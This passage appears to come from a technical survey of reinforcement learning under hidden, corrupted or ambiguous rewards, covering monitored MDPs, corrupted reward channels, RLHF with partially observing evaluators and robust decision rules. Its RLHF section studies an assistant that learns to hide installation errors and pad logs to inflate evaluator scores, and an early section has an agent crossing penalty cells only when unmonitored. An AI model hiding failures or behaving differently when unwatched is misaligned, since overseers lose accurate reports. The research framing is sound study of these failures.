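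The same thing happened in a 3 × 3 grid with rewards of 1 at the goal, −10 at penalty cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that counted unseen rewards as 0 walked over the penalty cells unmonitored, then asked for monitoring as it reached the goal. An agent that discarded steps without a visible reward also failed, because it learned only about monitored steps and so always asked for monitoring, which lost it 0.2 each time. In a version where a button switched the monitor on and off, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

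The method that succeeded in every version learns a table of average rewards from only the steps on which the monitor showed one, then uses the table to fill in the missing rewards. This works because the environment's reward does not depend on the monitor, so a penalty seen under monitoring also applies without it. Parisi and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions: the agent can get from any situation to any other, it can eventually see every reward, and the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the actual reward or nothing. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast as this method.

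### Planning for the worst hidden reward

The table's accuracy depends on the agent's exploration, and standard exploration methods can fail here. Many rely on optimism: the agent assumes that an untested action is excellent, tries it and lowers its estimate if the reward is worse than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin at the far end and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent keeps collecting the small coin. It does not see the reward, so its estimate never falls, and pressing the button seems to bring only the penalty. The paper's alternative, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, regularly sends the agent to the combination of state and action that it has tried least.

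That method's guarantee requires every reward to be visible under some circumstances. For unsolvable tasks, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, replace the objective: they assign the lowest possible value to every reward the agent can never see, and look for the optimal policy under the resulting reward function. Occupancies are never negative, so lowering a hidden reward cannot raise any policy's return. That function is therefore the worst case for every policy, and its optimal policy has the highest worst-case return. This is the *max-min return* rule, which the next section compares with other rules, although Kazemipour and colleagues call its solution "minimax-optimal". On the rubber mats, a robot that never sees the reward for a fast step would count it as 0 and drive carefully, which is a mistake if a fast step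 is worth 3.

The algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, repeats four steps.

1. From all the experience so far, estimate the environment's rewards (using only those the monitor showed), the monitor's rewards and the transition probabilities.
2. Build an *optimise* model, in which each estimate carries a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n after n relevant observations. Where the agent has never seen the environment's reward, use the lowest possible value with no bonus for that reward.
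3. Build an *observe* model, which pays the agent for trying actions whose environment reward it has never seen. After n failed attempts, the payment is 1 − exp(−c/n) for some constant c, plus a small exploration bonus. The first term is an upper confidence bound on the chance that another attempt will reveal the reward.
4. Before each episode, choose one of the two models, compute the best policy in it and follow that policy until the episode ends. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes among the first k grew only as log k.

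The observe episodes are necessary because a purely pessimistic agent would avoid every reward it had not seen, including those it could have seen with a little more effort.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's policy is within ε of the best worst-case value on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the longest episode length, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability that the monitor shows a reward. If a reward appears only 5 percent of the time, the bound is 20 times larger than if it always appears. A matching lower bound for a simpler problem shows that a better algorithm could not avoid this dependence on 1/ρ.

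One test environment was a grid with gold worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose reward the agent could never see. Even when the monitor showed rewards only 5 percent of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and reach the chest. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting them because its initial estimates of their rewards were random and never corrected. Giving Monitored MBIE-EB a model of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by 30 percent. Across 48 benchmarks from earlier work, it did better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

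The hidden cells in the grid were worth −10, so pessimism happened to be correct. Kazemipour and colleagues also describe a case in which a hidden action might lead to a snake or to treasure, and their agent would avoid it either way. The comparison depends on the starting guesses too. They note that Directed Exploration-Exploitation would eventually learn the same cautious policy if its starting guesses were pessimistic.

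### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

Rewards that the agent never sees often resemble ones it has seen, but the worst-case rule treats them as completely unknown. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to predict rewards for a robot that waters plants in a 10 × 10 room. A table for this task would need more than 10²¹ states. In one test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, but the robot watered plants properly in both halves, and the network's error was about the same in each. The task is formally unsolvable because the observations do not rule out that watering is harmful on the right. The network succeeded because the plants are the same on both sides.

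When the researchers added cacti to the right half, where watering one loses 1 point, the robot watered them about as often as the plants because it had no way to learn of the penalty. To make it more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks from different random starting points, which give similar predictions for familiar objects but may differ on new ones. They repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy against the most pessimistic of them. In a garden with several new kinds of plant, a robot trained with a single network watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. Compared with that robot, the cautious one watered the new kind about 80 percent less often and familiar plants 16 to 29 percent more often. Disagreement between networks is only an indirect sign of ignorance, so the policy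 will still water a cactus if all 500 make the same wrong prediction about it.

### Rewards that are wrong

A missing reward at least leaves a visible gap. A wrong one does not. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a *corruption function* C_s, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

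observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in an accurate state, but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. Averaging many observed rewards removes random noise but does not help here, because the shower gives the same wrong reward each time.

If the designer cannot rule out any true reward or any corruption function, the observed rewards are useless. Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* showing that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which each state's true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both.

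Suppose over t steps the best policy in the original environment would collect a total true reward of M, the worst would collect m, and the agent collects G. In the mirror image, the agent collects t − G and the best policy collects t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem. For the house robot, the theorem means the high score in the shower might be false, but so might the scores for baking cakes, and being in the shower might really be better.

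An agent can still perform badly when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues consider environments with no traps, in which the agent can stay in any state, high rewards are common and only two states are corrupt. Even an agent that knows this, and maximises the true reward it expects given its observations, can do almost as badly as possible. With ten possibly corrupt states, its regret can approach 0.9 per step, when the maximum reward is 1. Once it has observed every state's reward, the agent settles on the state that looks best. The same observations could have come from an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and a state with a low observed reward has the highest. Because the agent stays in the state it chose, it would never discover the mistake. One response is to choose at random among many states with high observed rewards, a form of quantilising that a later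 section discusses.

### Checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so a corrupt state can go undetected. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn about that state's reward while in other states. For example, a supervisor might evaluate a recording of the shower while the robot is in the kitchen, or the robot might learn from stories about places it is not in.

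Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit of decoupled feedback with two states whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, meaning it may give the agent false reports. Suppose the agent receives the same report in both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. At least one of the reports must be accurate, and they agree, so both are correct. Without decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report about each state only while it is in that state. If it receives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, either report could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. Only 1 and 0 is impossible, because it would make both reports false.

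Suppose that at most q states give false reports. The agent can learn every true reward if each state's reward is reported either by a state known to be safe or by more than 2q different states. In the second case, at least q + 1 reports are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if at most two of a warehouse's docking stations are faulty, reports from five stations are enough to determine an aisle's score. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such feedback learns the true reward in finite expected time, and that if it maximises expected true reward, its average regret per step then tends to zero.

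These guarantees rely on strong assumptions, including that the agent can travel between any two states. This excludes a floor where the robot can fall and never get up. In the proof, the agent explores at random until it has received every report. With 20 states, 4 actions and at most 5 expected steps between any two states, the proof's bound is about 170 billion steps. A better exploration method could be much faster, but the bound does not guarantee fast learning.

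Above all, the errors must depend on where the agent is, so that most places give accurate reports. Five docking stations with separate sensors may meet this condition. But if all five get their scores from one program with a bug, they will give the same wrong score, and the vote will make it look more reliable. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational supervisors and systematically biased evaluations probably require other assumptions.

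### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's work can make the same mistake repeatedly because they all lack the same information. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of runs and the system learns a return function from their choices. The usual approach applies the Boltzmann model to whole runs, which gives the probability that a person prefers run x to run y as

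P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(x) − G(y)))),

where G is the true return. With enough comparisons of every pair, these probabilities reveal every difference in return, which fixes G up to an added constant and therefore fixes the best policy.

This argument requires the evaluator to see each run in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of a run, form a belief about the rest, and compare the returns they expect under that belief. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that installation fails half the time, and that an evaluator who sees a short log without errors thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it succeeded and a 25 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure.

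| Run | True return | What the evaluator sees | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, short log | 4 | No errors | 2.75 |
| Success, long log that proves it | 3 | Proof of success | 3 |
| Failure, error shown | 0 | An error | 0 |
| Failure, error hidden | −1 | No errors | 2.75 |

The best policy writes short logs and shows errors, which gives an average true return of 2. Training on the evaluator's comparisons instead favours writing long logs after a success and hiding errors after a failure. The average return the evaluator expects rises from 1.4 to 2.9, while the true average falls from 2 to 1.

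Lang and colleagues name two failures, and this policy shows both. Hiding errors is *deceptive inflation*, in which the evaluator overestimates the assistant's work by more than under the best policy, making the work look better. Writing needlessly long logs is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating its work. Neither failure requires the assistant to intend to deceive.

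They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if standard RLHF leads to a suboptimal policy and what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened. This is because a policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks at least as good as the best one but has a lower true return, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

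In the example, the evaluator's belief stays at 75 percent even after the assistant starts hiding every error. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would adjust this belief. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true returns would then be equal, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can take them into account when interpreting the comparisons. For the assistant, the comparisons then reveal the returns of the two runs that the evaluator can identify, 3 and 0, up to a constant. For the other two, they reveal only a weighted average:

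0.75 × G(success, short log) + 0.25 × G(failure, error hidden) = 2.75.

The true returns of 4 and −1 satisfy this equation, but so do 3 and 2. In the second case, the assistant should hide its errors. Further comparisons would only confirm the average. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the changes to the return function that leave all the evaluator's expectations the same. They prove that the feedback determines the return function up to a constant and this ambiguity, which can be large enough to permit arbitrarily high regret.

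In other cases the ambiguity disappears, because returns are sums of rewards for individual states and the same states can occur in several runs. If the designer knows from other runs that hiding an error always lowers the return by 1 point, then a hidden failure is worth 0 − 1 = −1, and the equation gives 4 for a success with a short log. The designer thus recovers the true returns even though the evaluator still cannot tell the two runs apart.

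The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the belief model. If the designer thinks the evaluator's confidence in a short log is 80 percent instead of 75, a success with a short log appears to be worth 3.7. That value is wrong but still exceeds the 3 for a long log, so the assistant behaves correctly. If the designer thinks the confidence is 95 percent, the value falls to 2.9 and the assistant goes back to writing long logs. In small experiments, Lang and colleagues found that modelling the evaluator's limited view improved performance. They also give a theoretical result on robustness to errors in the belief model. But they assume the designer knows what evaluators believe after every possible observation, and they leave out systems that describe their own results to the evaluator, such as one that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing.

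The comparisons alone do not show whether the belief model is right. A designer can test it by showing evaluators a sample of runs twice, first with the usual view and then with the full record. After the first viewing, the designer measures their beliefs by asking what they think happened. The change in their scores after the second viewing shows how far they had overestimated or underestimated the agent's work. The sample has to include runs from the newly trained policy, because training may have made hidden failures much more common than they were when the evaluators formed their beliefs.

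## Choosing a policy when several rewards remain possible

A designer who has used all the available evidence may still have several candidate rewards and must choose a policy anyway. Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a parcel in three ways. Policy A cuts across a patch of floor marked with yellow tape, policy B follows the edge of the patch, and policy C goes the long way round. No demonstrator has worked near the tape, so three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Under R₁ and R₂, speed matters and the tape means little, but under R₃, crossing the patch does serious damage.

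### Five rules applied to one choice

The table shows each policy's return under each reward, then its score under four decision rules, assuming the three rewards are equally likely. Bold marks the policy each rule selects.

| Policy | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average of worst two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −8 | **4** | −8 | 10 | 1 |
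| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | **5** | **2.5** |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 8 | 2 |

The simplest rule needs no score. The designer adopts any reward that fits and plans as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli note that most existing methods of learning a reward do this. The rule takes little computation, and it is safe if every candidate has the same best policy. In this example, the result is A if the software happens to return R₁ or R₂, and C if it returns R₃. It is never B, because B is not the best policy under any single candidate. The designer also gets no estimate of how much reward the choice could lose.

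Maximising the *average return* requires a probability for each candidate reward, and suits a designer who trusts those probabilities and does not mind risk. A small change in the probabilities can change which policy is best. If R₁ and R₂ are equally likely, A is best when the probability of R₃ is below 36 percent, B is best between 36 and 64 percent, and C is best above 64 percent.

*Max-min return* needs no probabilities. It selects C, which guarantees a return of 2 as long as the true reward is one of the three. Under R₁ and R₂, however, C earns 8 less than the 10 that A would have earned.

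*Minimax regret* also needs no probabilities. A policy's regret is how far its return falls below that of the best policy under the same reward, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The best returns under R₁, R₂ and R₃ are 10, 10 and 2, so the regrets are (0, 0, 10) for A, (4, 5, 2) for B and (8, 8, 0) for C. The rule therefore picks B, whose return is within 5 of the best whichever reward is true. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, warn that maximising either the average or the minimum return can favour a policy that falls far below the optimum in some case. In this example, A does so under R₃ and C does so under R₁.

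*Conditional value at risk* is the average return over the worst share of candidates, here two-thirds. For B, the two lowest returns are 5 and 0, which average 2.5. Using this rule requires probabilities and a choice of how large the share is.

### Low returns and avoidable losses

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret to max-min return because minimax regret penalises a policy only where another would have done better. Max-min return penalises a policy for a low return even if every alternative is just as bad.

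Max-min return can fail to distinguish between any of the policies. Suppose the designer knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1. A constant reward always fits an optimal demonstrator, so a reward of −1 everywhere is in the feasible set. It gives every policy a return of −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible, so all policies tie under max-min return. Under the same reward every policy has a regret of 0, so it has no effect on minimax regret. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, describe a similar problem in choosing medical or social treatments from limited data, where max-min often ranks all treatment rules equally.

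A designer can reduce the largest regret further by randomising. Suppose the robot chooses A with probability 3/13 and B with probability 10/13 before each delivery. Its expected regret is

- 10/13 × 4 = 40/13 under R₁,
- 10/13 × 5 = 50/13 under R₂, and
- 3/13 × 10 + 10/13 × 2 = 50/13 under R₃.

The largest average regret is 50/13, or about 3.85, compared with 5 for B alone. Choosing A more often would raise the regret under R₃, and choosing it less often would raise the regret under R₂. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the general condition for two treatments. The minimax-regret rule randomises if the evidence allows either one to be better, and otherwise picks the better one. The limit of 3.85 applies to the average over many draws, so on a single delivery the robot may still choose A when R₃ is true, with a regret of 10.

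Guggenberger and Huang treat minimax regret as a game against an antagonistic nature, which picks the state of the world that makes regret largest. In the example, nature's best strategy is to choose R₂ with probability 8/13 and R₃ with probability 5/13. A and B then both have an average return of 40/13, and C has 2. The randomised policy therefore also maximises average return for someone who thinks R₁ impossible and R₃ 38 percent likely. A designer who uses minimax regret doesn't have to state a prior, but the resulting choice still matches one. The payoffs alone determine that prior, so it reflects no evidence about which reward is true.

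Another drawback of the rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose an engineer adds a policy D with returns of −10, 16 and −10. The best return under R₂ rises from 10 to 16, so B's largest regret becomes 11, while A's is still 10. Without randomising, the designer should now switch from B to A, although D has a regret of 20. Anyone using minimax regret therefore has to check which policies provide the best return under each reward, and whether the robot could really carry them out.

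### Averaging over the worst candidates

Conditional value at risk ranges from the lowest return, as in max-min, when the share includes only the worst candidate, to the average return when it includes all candidates. In the example, C is best for shares below 56 percent, B from 56 to 92 percent, and A above 92 percent.

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) apply this measure to rewards inferred from demonstrations. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner faces much less risk from an unfamiliar floor pattern. Even a car, though, might never join a busy motorway if it guarded only against the worst case.

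Their method, BROIL, first draws N rewards from a probability distribution over candidates, which may come from demonstrations or earlier tasks. If q is the share, the conditional value at risk of a policy with occupancy η is the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

σ − (1/q) × (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, σ − η · Rᵢ).

The sum measures how far each return falls short of σ. For B, setting σ = 5 gives shortfalls of 0, 0 and 5, which average 5/3. Dividing by q = 2/3 gives 2.5, and subtracting this from σ gives 2.5, as in the table. Because returns are linear in η, a linear programme can find the best η and σ together. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. The designer can also maximise λ times the average return plus (1 − λ) times the conditional value at risk, with λ between 0 and 1.

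They tested this on the problem of when to replace machine parts in a factory. Replacement is expensive, while leaving an ageing machine alone usually costs little but may cost a great deal. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and measured risk over the worst 1 percent. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part, since doing nothing was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values greatly reduced losses in the worst cases and lowered the average return only slightly.

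A designer can also measure a policy's advantage over a *reference policy*, a known policy such as the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call this version *baseline regret*, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator's rather than the optimal one. They compared the two versions on a grid of white and red cells, where a demonstration showed some preference for white but not how bad red was. When maximising the worst 5 percent of returns, the agent took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them. When maximising the worst 5 percent of advantages over the demonstrator, it avoided red altogether, because the demonstrator had crossed only white cells and a large penalty for white would have lowered the demonstrator's return too.

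In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the agent imitates the demonstrator where the reward is very uncertain, but can improve on them where the evidence clearly shows that a state is good or bad.

All these results depend on the initial distribution. If it gives R₃ zero probability, the damage from crossing the tape does not affect the choice of policy, even at the most cautious setting.

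### One reward in place of many

Averaging has a great computational advantage: the designer never has to plan for each candidate separately. Suppose candidate Rᵢ has weight wᵢ and its best achievable return is Jᵢ*. The average regret of a policy with occupancy η is

Σ wᵢ (Jᵢ* − η · Rᵢ) = Σ wᵢ Jᵢ* − η · (Σ wᵢ Rᵢ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising return under a single reward, the weighted average of the candidates. In the example, the average regrets of A, B and C are 3.3, 3.7 and 5.3, which gives the same ranking as the average returns. Lazzati and Metelli prove this equivalence for continuous feasible sets, including when the robot moves to a new environment or must keep some cost within a budget.

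The designer must still decide how to weight an infinite set of feasible rewards. If a reward fits an optimal demonstrator, so does any positive multiple of it, so the set is unbounded and has no average until the designer restricts it to a bounded part. The average over that part is called the *reward centroid*.

A common prior gives equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, which form a hypercube with one dimension for each state-action pair. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some policies over others. In their example, an agent in state s can stay there or move to state t, where it has two actions that both keep it in t. If the agent is very patient, staying in s is best only if the reward for staying is higher than both rewards in t. With three independent random rewards, the chance of this is 1/3. The agent has four deterministic policies, because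 it must also choose an action for t. The two that stay in s are each optimal with probability 1/6, and the two that move are each optimal with probability 1/3. Using this prior therefore in effect assumes that the demonstrator will probably move.

To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the value of each state under the best policy and the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus that of the best action in the same state. With suitable bounds, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. They use this weighting as a mathematical device and do not claim that real rewards are distributed this way. Treating policies equally is still an assumption, since it counts a purposeful route as no more likely than aimless wandering. The volumes may also become unequal in a new environment.

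With these bounds, the centroid has a simple formula. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the feasible rewards are the shaped versions of α log π(a|s):

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Here V can be any function of the state. Within the bounds, V(s) is positive as often as it is negative, so the terms containing V average to zero. Dividing the average reward by α leaves log π(a|s). Van der Laan and colleagues chose this reward as a convenient member of the feasible set, and averaging gives another reason to choose it.

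For an optimal demonstrator, a similar calculation gives a centroid of 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for every other action in the same state. In a state that the demonstrator never visits, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of the ratio of π(a|s) to the probability of the most likely action in that state.

These formulas require only demonstrations, and few of them if the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose the demonstrator visits 20 states, each appearing in at least a tenth of the recordings. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, 60 recordings are enough to obtain the exact centroid with 95 percent probability. If the behaviour model is right, a policy optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward in the demonstrator's own environment. For example, if a soft-optimal demonstrator drives carefully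 on 73 percent of steps, the robot learns to drive carefully on every step.

### When repeating the demonstrator's actions is wrong

Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids on a 10 × 10 grid where the controls are reversed in the new environment, so the "left" action moves the agent right. For an optimal demonstrator who moved right for a few steps and then stopped, planning with the centroid led the learner to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same cells as far as it could. The learner's policy closely resembled one built to match the demonstrator's occupancy. The main difference was that the centroid gave equal importance to every cell the demonstrator had visited, regardless of how often. The results for soft-optimal and Boltzmann demonstrators were similar.

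Whether the learner should repeat the demonstrator's action depends on why the demonstrator took it. A receptionist who greets every visitor should probably do the same in another building, because the greeting matters in itself. A driver who turns left at a junction to get home should not turn left there after a flood has closed the road. If the demonstrator in the grid pressed "right" to reach an exit on the right, pressing "right" with reversed controls moves the learner away from the exit.

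The warehouse robot can make the same mistake. For the soft-optimal demonstrator who drives carefully on 73 percent of steps, the centroid is the reward worked out earlier, which gives −0.31 for a careful step, −1.31 for a fast one and 0 for lying toppled. The robot will therefore drive carefully on the rubber mats. If the true reward is 2 for a careful step and 0 for lying toppled, a fast step is worth 3.3, and careful driving has a regret of about 13.

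On ice where any fast step topples the robot, careful driving has a centroid return of −3.1, while taking one fast step and then lying toppled has a centroid return of −1.31. The policy that maximizes centroid return therefore topples the robot on purpose, which the demonstrator did not do, and gives up about 17 in true return. This happens because the averaging treated a high value for lying toppled as no less plausible than a low one, which is reasonable only without any prior knowledge of warehouses.

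Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work found that the reward log π(a|s) can cause errors in new environments. They intend the centroid for designers who have no other information. A designer who knows that falls are bad should include that knowledge before averaging. If the actions have different effects in the new environment, the designer may also want to ask the demonstrator, before deployment, whether they would still choose the same ones.

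### The effect of scale

An optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward, but all the scoring rules depend on that scale. The table shows which one of the three policies each rule selects, without randomising, if we change the units of R₃ or add a constant to it.

| Change to R₃ | Average return | Max-min return | Minimax regret | Worst two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
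| None | A | C | B | B |
| Add 10 to every return | A | B | B | A |
| Double every return | B | C | B | B |
| Divide every return by 5 | A | C | A | A |

When γ = 0.9, adding 1 per step to one candidate reward adds 10 to every policy's return under that reward. This cannot change the average rule's choice or any regret, because it affects all policies equally. But it can change which reward produces the lowest returns, and therefore which policy is chosen under max-min return or conditional value at risk. Measuring returns relative to a reference policy removes this problem, since the added constant cancels.

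Multiplying a reward is harder to guard against. Doubling R₃ gives it twice as much influence on the average, and dividing it by 5 makes the damage from crossing the tape look minor. Without a limit on scale, worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy, in which case minimax regret can't distinguish between them. Lazzati and Metelli construct a new environment where this happens.

A designer could rescale each candidate reward so that its best policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This makes the results independent of the original units, but assumes that the same amount is at stake under every candidate. That assumption is clearly false if R₃ concerns a broken shelf and R₁ concerns a ten-second delay. The designer then needs evidence about magnitudes, such as the price of a repair or how many seconds of delay a manager would accept to avoid a broken shelf.

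### Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

The choice of rule matters less if the designer can first shrink the feasible set. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli give a three-part framework for judging whether shrinking the set is necessary.

1. Each piece of feedback is a constraint on the true reward. For example, "this demonstrator's regret is at most 5" excludes some rewards, and so does "Alice prefers this run to that one".
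2. The intended use of the reward defines a loss L(R, x), the cost of giving answer x if R is the true reward. For planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. For estimating how much better one policy is than another, x is a number and the loss is its distance from the true difference.
3. The robust answer is the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss is the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for this use.

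When several rewards remain possible, minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret across those rewards is smallest. The same rule extends to tasks other than planning by choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. The loss that remains is a measure of how informative the evidence is. If the task is to report a reward, the answer chosen this way may lie outside the set of feasible rewards, because it has to be close to all of them at once.

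Evidence that is sufficient for choosing a policy in one environment can be inadequate in another. Suppose again that a careful step is worth 2, lying toppled is worth 0, and an optimal demonstrator always drives carefully, so that a fast step is worth between 0 and 4. On the original floor, careful driving is optimal for every value in this range, so the uninformativeness is 0. On the mats, careful driving returns 20 and fast driving returns anything from 0 to 40. Either policy could have a regret of 20. The designer does best by tossing a coin to choose between them, which limits the expected regret to 10, so the uninformativeness is 10. The second demonstrator from an earlier section, who narrowed the range to between 3 and 4, would reduce the uninformativeness on the mats to 0.

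Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL estimates how much better one policy is than another. It first estimates occupancies and transition probabilities from data, then searches the feasible set for the smallest possible difference in return, m, and the largest, M. Both searches are convex problems, which makes them efficient to solve. The robust answer is the midpoint of the interval from m to M, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the interval's width, (M − m)/2.

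One example of Rob-ReL used a three-lane road, where a simulated person called Alice valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner did not know these values. It had to estimate from six pieces of feedback how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The differences consistent with the feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, the midpoint, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. A learner that adopted an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64, if its estimate was at one end of the range and the true difference at the other.

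The bound is more useful than the estimate here. Because the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback do not establish which policy Alice prefers. Someone who needs to know should collect more feedback, even though the estimate was fairly accurate. If an error of 0.82 would make no practical difference, more feedback would waste Alice's time.

Adding a correct constraint never increases uninformativeness, but reduces it only if the constraint excludes rewards that matter for the intended use. A wrong behaviour model can make the bound misleadingly small. Rob-ReL's guarantee also assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. No reward can do this if the designer declares a demonstrator exactly optimal, because no demonstrator's return can exceed the best possible return. The designer must therefore allow for at least a small regret.

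### Asking about the rewards that matter

If what is known about the reward is too uninformative, the next step is to decide what to ask. Regan and Boutilier use questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so an interviewer can turn the question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

On the mats, we only need to ask whether a fast step is worth at least 2. If it is, driving fast is optimal; otherwise, driving carefully is. Either answer removes all the regret, even though the value of a fast step remains uncertain by 2. Asking how bad it is to lie toppled would not help, because the robot cannot fall on the mats.

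Regan and Boutilier's procedure generalises this. After each answer, it computes the minimax-regret policy, the reward under which that policy has the largest regret, and the best policy under that reward. It scores each pair of state and action by multiplying the width of the reward's remaining range by the pair's occupancy under each of the two policies, and taking the larger product. The next question is whether the reward for the highest-scoring pair lies in the upper or lower half of its range. The designer can stop once the minimax regret is small enough.

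In tests on 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the procedure brought the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. When the largest possible regret reached zero, 68 percent of the original uncertainty remained, measured as the total width of the ranges. Always asking about the widest range reduced that total to 16 percent but lowered regret more slowly.

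A larger test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Minimax regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 percent of the pairs. When max-min return guided the questions instead, they covered 68 percent of the pairs and produced worse policies. These tests used simulated users who always answered correctly. With real people, one mistaken answer could permanently remove the true reward from the feasible set.

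### The cost of computing a robust policy

A minimax-regret policy is easy to compute for a short list of candidate rewards in a known environment. The designer calculates the best return under each candidate, then solves a linear programme for the occupancy measure that minimises the largest regret across the candidates. The resulting policy may be randomised.

Minimising worst-case regret becomes harder when each reward can lie anywhere in a range. The worst case is always at a corner of the feasible set, but 50 independent ranges have 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Song and Marrero recall a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that minimising worst-case regret with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as problems grow. Optimising max-min return over such sets requires only linear programming.

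Regan and Boutilier find the best policy against a few candidate rewards, search for the reward that gives that policy the largest regret, add it to the candidates and repeat. This avoids listing all the corners. The search is the slow step, so they also tried an approximate version, whose error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 percent. This version can only underestimate the minimax regret, so a designer who relies on it may stop asking questions too early.

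In Guggenberger and Huang's similar method, the decision maker and nature take turns responding to each other's past choices. Such problems can be hard in general, but in one with about 10¹³⁶³⁶ deterministic rules, the method took 51 minutes on a desktop computer to find a randomised rule whose largest regret matched the known optimum almost exactly.

### Keeping more than one policy

Sometimes the true reward will become known just before the robot starts work, for example when a safety officer arrives and explains the tape. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos et al., 2026) studies how to prepare a few policies in advance and choose between them once the uncertainty is gone. In the example, preparing A and C reduces the regret to zero under all three rewards, so the compromise B is unnecessary. In the paper's tests, which also covered uncertain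 transitions, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. Finding the best set is NP-hard, even for a single policy if it must be deterministic.

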